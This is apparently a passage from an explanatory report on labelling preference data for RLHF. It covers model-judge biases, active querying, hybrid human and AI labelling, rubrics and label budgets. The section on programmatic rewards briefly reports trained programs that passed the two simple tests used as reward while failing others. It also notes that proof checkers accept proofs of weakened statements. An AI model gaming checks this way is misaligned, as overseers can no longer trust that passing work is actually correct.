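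Length and familiar style can also mislead a model acting as a judge. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rated the padded answer as better 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The researchers also found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers had too little data to be sure that models favor their own answers. These models are long out of date, so the results show which biases to test for but don't measure how large those biases are today.

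Buying more labels from the same judge doesn't remove such biases. Suppose a judge is always wrong about 15% of pairs and makes random mistakes on a tenth of the others. A single label is wrong

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 23.5%

of the time. Asking 15 times and taking the majority removes almost all the random mistakes, but the error rate never falls below 15%.

Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large write several explanations for each pair and averaged the verdicts. Using 16 explanations instead of 4 changed agreement with people by at most 0.4 percentage points. All the averaged versions did worse than a single explanation made of the model's most probable words, probably because the more varied explanations were of lower quality.

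Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models that learned from similar training data may share the same biases.

A small set of human labels can at least measure the bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats a model judge as biased whenever its probability of preferring an answer differs from people's, and studies how to combine many model labels with fewer human ones. In the simplest case, suppose a model prefers the longer answer in 60% of 100,000 pairs. People also judge 500 of those pairs and prefer the longer answer 8 points less often than the model does. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of 52% for the whole set. If the model agrees with people on 78% of pairs, the margin of error is about four points, almost all of it from having only 500 human labels.

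The correction applies to the average and doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It can also miss a bias that the developer didn't think to look for.

### Human labels are biased too

Counting a model's disagreement with people as an error assumes that the people are right, but raters also tend to favor confident answers and answers that agree with their views. In Google's experiment, the system trained on human feedback sometimes made up plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, where the system trained on AI feedback didn't. The system trained on AI feedback wrote clumsier sentences. A small blind test on 70 examples confirmed neither pattern.

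This reply is strong for factual questions. If a model checks a claim that a hurried rater would have skipped, its label is better even though it lowers the agreement rate. The reply is much weaker for questions of taste, because the developer is trying to learn people's preferences, and a model that differs from them is wrong about them.

Replacing human raters with one model also makes biases more uniform, because the model applies the same biases to every pair it compares, while forty raters share only some of theirs. Lee and colleagues recommend carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

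### Asking where an answer will help

Active querying keeps human raters but asks them fewer questions. A common version trains several reward models, each starting from different random settings, on the labels collected so far. The models then predict the outcomes of comparisons that nobody has judged. The system sends people the pairs on which the predictions differ most, adds their answers to the data, retrains the models and repeats the process.

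Disagreement among reward models helps show which pairs are worth sending to human raters. If five models all predict that raters will choose A over B half the time, raters are probably evenly split, and one more human judgement will teach the models little. If some models predict 10% and others 90%, the average may still be 50%, but a few human judgements would show which models are wrong.

Selecting questions by a model's uncertainty can produce unhelpful ones, even when the uncertainty is measured well. Christiano and colleagues chose clips this way in 2017, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) notes that it made performance worse on some of their tasks. The pairs a reward model is most uncertain about may be strange or unclear clips that have little to do with good behaviour.

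Cercola and colleagues instead choose comparisons based on both uncertainty and the strength of the candidates. In a simple mathematical test with simulated preferences, weighting the two equally required the fewest comparisons.

### Pairs with a clear winner

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of choosing which answers to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote an answer. A group of reward models estimated the quality of each answer and how uncertain that estimate was, and a selection rule picked two answers for a judge to compare. The researchers then trained an assistant and, separately, a reward model on the judge's labels. The table shows how much each improved on its starting score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

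| Which two answers the rule picks | Assistant's average gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two that may each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One probably good and one probably bad (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair of answers produced a worse assistant than choosing a pair at random. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the improvement was below the researchers' threshold for a meaningful difference. The best results came from choosing pairs with a large gap in quality. Melikidze and colleagues think this is because comparing a good answer with a poor one gives a clearer training signal than comparing two strong answers. This fits Meta's experience with Llama 2, whose reward models did little better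 than chance at predicting which of two answers of similar quality people would prefer.

With the two best rules, assistants trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons outperformed those trained on 60,000 chosen at random. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full set without active selection. The approach needed fewer labels but more computing than the usual method, because the researchers had all 30 models answer every prompt.

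A language model made all the judgements. Pairs with a clear winner might be even more useful when humans judge them, since humans would make fewer mistakes on such pairs, but the experiment didn't test this.

Another rule needed no judge to label the answers. It always paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's was better. Assistants trained on these pairs improved by 0.137, the highest figure in the test. But the reward model improved by only 0.100, and assistants trained on the pairs with two other methods did much worse.

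### A tournament for answers

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrowed a method from chess. In a Swiss tournament, players with similar scores meet in each round, so nobody wastes a game on an opponent they are certain to beat. Their version pairs items according to

information = P(A beats B) × P(B beats A)

This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 if one item has a 90% chance of winning, so the method favours close contests.

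In a simulation with 100 items, the tournament needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Comparing random pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model took more than 17,500 comparisons to rank the items more accurately than the tournament did, so the tournament used about 86% fewer. The raters were simulated, and they were inconsistent only in ways the researchers had programmed.

The tournament is designed to pair items of similar quality, while ActiveUltraFeedback got its best results from pairs of unequal quality. A system must find out which of two similar items is better to rank 100 items accurately, but it can often ignore small differences when teaching an assistant what good answers look like. The tournament is therefore better suited to ranking finished assistants than to collecting training data. It also runs in rounds, so raters have to wait for the next set of pairs.

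Active querying sometimes fails to reduce the number of labels needed. Hakimi and colleagues tested four methods of choosing which TikTok comments to label, and none reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from humans or a model. They had already used a model to remove comments unrelated to immigration, which may have left few uninformative comments for active querying to skip.

### Sending people the hard items

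Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a paper mainly from Microsoft, use both kinds of rater. A language model first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. For each pair, the system then calculates

gap = reward of the answer the model chose − reward of the answer it rejected

A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern of the other labels, so the system accepts it. A small or negative gap suggests a hard pair or a mistake, much as a label that contradicts the prediction can indicate a troll. The system reverses the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone, and people judge the pairs with the next most negative gaps. The system then trains a new reward model on the accepted and corrected labels and repeats the process.

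Xu and colleagues report that this matched the accuracy of full human labelling on two public datasets, one of summaries and one of assistant replies, while people judged only 6% to 7% of the pairs. In a dataset of 92,000 comparisons, people would judge about 6,000. Assistants trained on the resulting labels did better than those trained on human labels alone, possibly because the process also filters out some human mistakes.

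This approach is weak against errors that the judging model makes consistently. If the judge always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns to prefer them too, and the wrong labels get large positive gaps, so those pairs are not sent to people for labelling. Xu and colleagues do have people check a few of the most trusted labels, but fewer than one in a thousand, which is more likely to reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task than a moderate bias. Also sending people a random sample of pairs would cost more but give them a chance to find such errors.

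*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) starts with a small number of labels and uses a simple classifier, based on a language model's internal activity, to label the remaining pairs. The comparison system was trained on the original 50,000 labels, about a hundred times as many as the classifier started with. With one training method, human judges preferred the system trained with the classifier's labels. With another method, DPO, that system did worse than the comparison system but still better than one trained on random labels. The human test was small, and the difference between the two methods suggests that some kinds of training tolerate wrong labels much better than others.

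### Getting more from each judgement

A rater who has read two long answers knows more than which one is better, and recording the rest takes little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing the better of two answers took people 419 seconds on average. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked, and explaining why, brought this to 455 seconds, only 9% more. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and every rewrite gave a new pair of a worse and a better version. One session produced about 10.4 pairs instead of one, so the time per pair fell from 419 seconds to

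455 / 10.4 ≈ 44 seconds

The extra pairs aren't independent human judgements, because they depend on the assumption that the rewrite is an improvement. But the system can learn from them which part of the answer was at fault, which it can't learn from a plain comparison.

Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, proposes asking a detailed question instead of a quick one when it provides more information per unit of time and effort. For example, a question that takes 15% longer but provides twice the information is well worth asking. Burnat cites a study of 83 roofing professionals in which asking how much one feature would have to change to make two options equally good took about 15% more time and effort than asking for a simple choice. In simulations, his method asked mostly simple questions on easy problems and more of the detailed ones on hard problems.

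### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check answers in place of human raters, whose judgements can be affected by tiredness or by an answer's confident tone. The program can run code against tests, compare an arithmetic answer with the known result, or check every step of a formal mathematical proof. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this as replacing subjective preferences with rewards that can be checked externally.

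People still have to choose the problems, write the tests and make sure the reference answers are correct. A bad test does more harm than a single bad label because it gives the wrong reward to every answer that triggers its flaw. When Wen and colleagues based the reward on only the two simplest tests, the resulting programs passed those tests but failed many others.

Proof checkers are stricter, but they check only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a theorem into formal language, the statement may be much easier to prove than the real theorem, and the checker will accept the proof. A mathematician therefore has to read the statement, although not the proof.

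A correct result can also be unsatisfactory in other ways. A program may pass all its tests but be impossible to maintain, and a proof may be correct but teach a reader nothing. Developers who care about such qualities need another source of reward for them.

### Scoring criteria written by experts

No program can check whether medical advice is good, but a doctor can list what good advice should contain, and a model can then compare each answer with the list. Lambert describes such lists, called rubrics, as a way to extend reinforcement learning to areas without checkable answers.

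For a question about sudden chest pain, the list might give 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 2 for naming other warning signs and 1 for using plain language, and subtract 4 for suggesting that the user wait until morning. An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain language but names no other warning signs gets 6 of the 8 available points, a reward of 0.75.

The expert works once per question instead of once per answer. Suppose a doctor takes 30 minutes to write a list for each of 1,000 questions, and the system produces 64 answers to each question during training. Writing the lists takes 500 hours. Judging all 64,000 answers at five minutes each would take more than 5,300 hours.

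The model's task is also easier than choosing the better answer overall. It only has to decide whether the answer mentions an ambulance, so length and style are less likely to influence its judgement. The TikTok experiment supports this, since GPT-5.2's labels were useful only when the researchers replaced one broad question with two narrow ones.

However, the list can be incomplete. If the doctor forgets to penalise invented statistics, an answer can contain any number of them and still get full marks. A doctor reading the answers would probably notice them, but with a list, the omission affects every answer to that question until someone reads a sample of high-scoring ones. The weights also depend on judgement, and two doctors might reasonably disagree about whether plain language deserves one point or three.

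### What $10,000 buys

In 2023, Google estimated that labelling a comparison cost $0.67 with a crowd worker and $0.06 with a model. The nearest public figure for expert work is $17.60, what each of Meta's Llama 2 comparisons would have cost at market rates. Meta's raters had passed several tests but weren't specialists, so comparisons by doctors or lawyers would probably cost more.

The table assumes, for illustration, that the model is right on 80% of pairs, crowd raters on 84% and expert raters on 95%.

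| How the developer spends $10,000 | Pairs labelled | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | 568 | 540 | 28 |
| Crowd raters | 14,925 | 12,537 | 2,388 |
| Model | 166,667 | 133,333 | 33,333 |
| Mixture, with crowd checks at random | 50,000 | 40,130 | 9,870 |
| Mixture, with crowd checks only on wrong labels | 50,000 | 42,730 | 7,270 |

In the mixture, the model labels 50,000 pairs for $3,000, and crowd raters recheck 3,250 of them for about $2,180. The developer spends the remaining $4,820 on expert judgements of another 274 pairs, which it keeps for testing.

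Rechecking pairs at random barely improves the labels, because four out of five were already right. The model made 10,000 mistakes and the budget covers only 3,250 checks, so even a perfect method of finding the mistakes would raise accuracy only from 80% to about 85%. Xu and colleagues report matching full human labelling with this few checks, which requires the system to learn from the corrections and apply them to similar pairs that nobody rechecked.

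If the developer only wants a better summariser, Google's results suggest spending nearly the whole budget on model labels. For medical advice, 166,667 labels from a model with a consistent misconception could do more harm than good, and 568 expert comparisons would be too few to train a good reward model. The same experts might be more useful writing scoring criteria. The 274 test pairs are worth paying for either way, because the developer could use them to estimate the accuracy of the other labels to within about four or five percentage points.

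Cheaper models won't reduce what the developer spends on people. If model labels cost a tenth as much, labelling the 50,000 pairs would cost $300 instead of $3,000. If the developer spent the difference on about 4,000 more crowd checks, more than nine-tenths of the budget would go to people.
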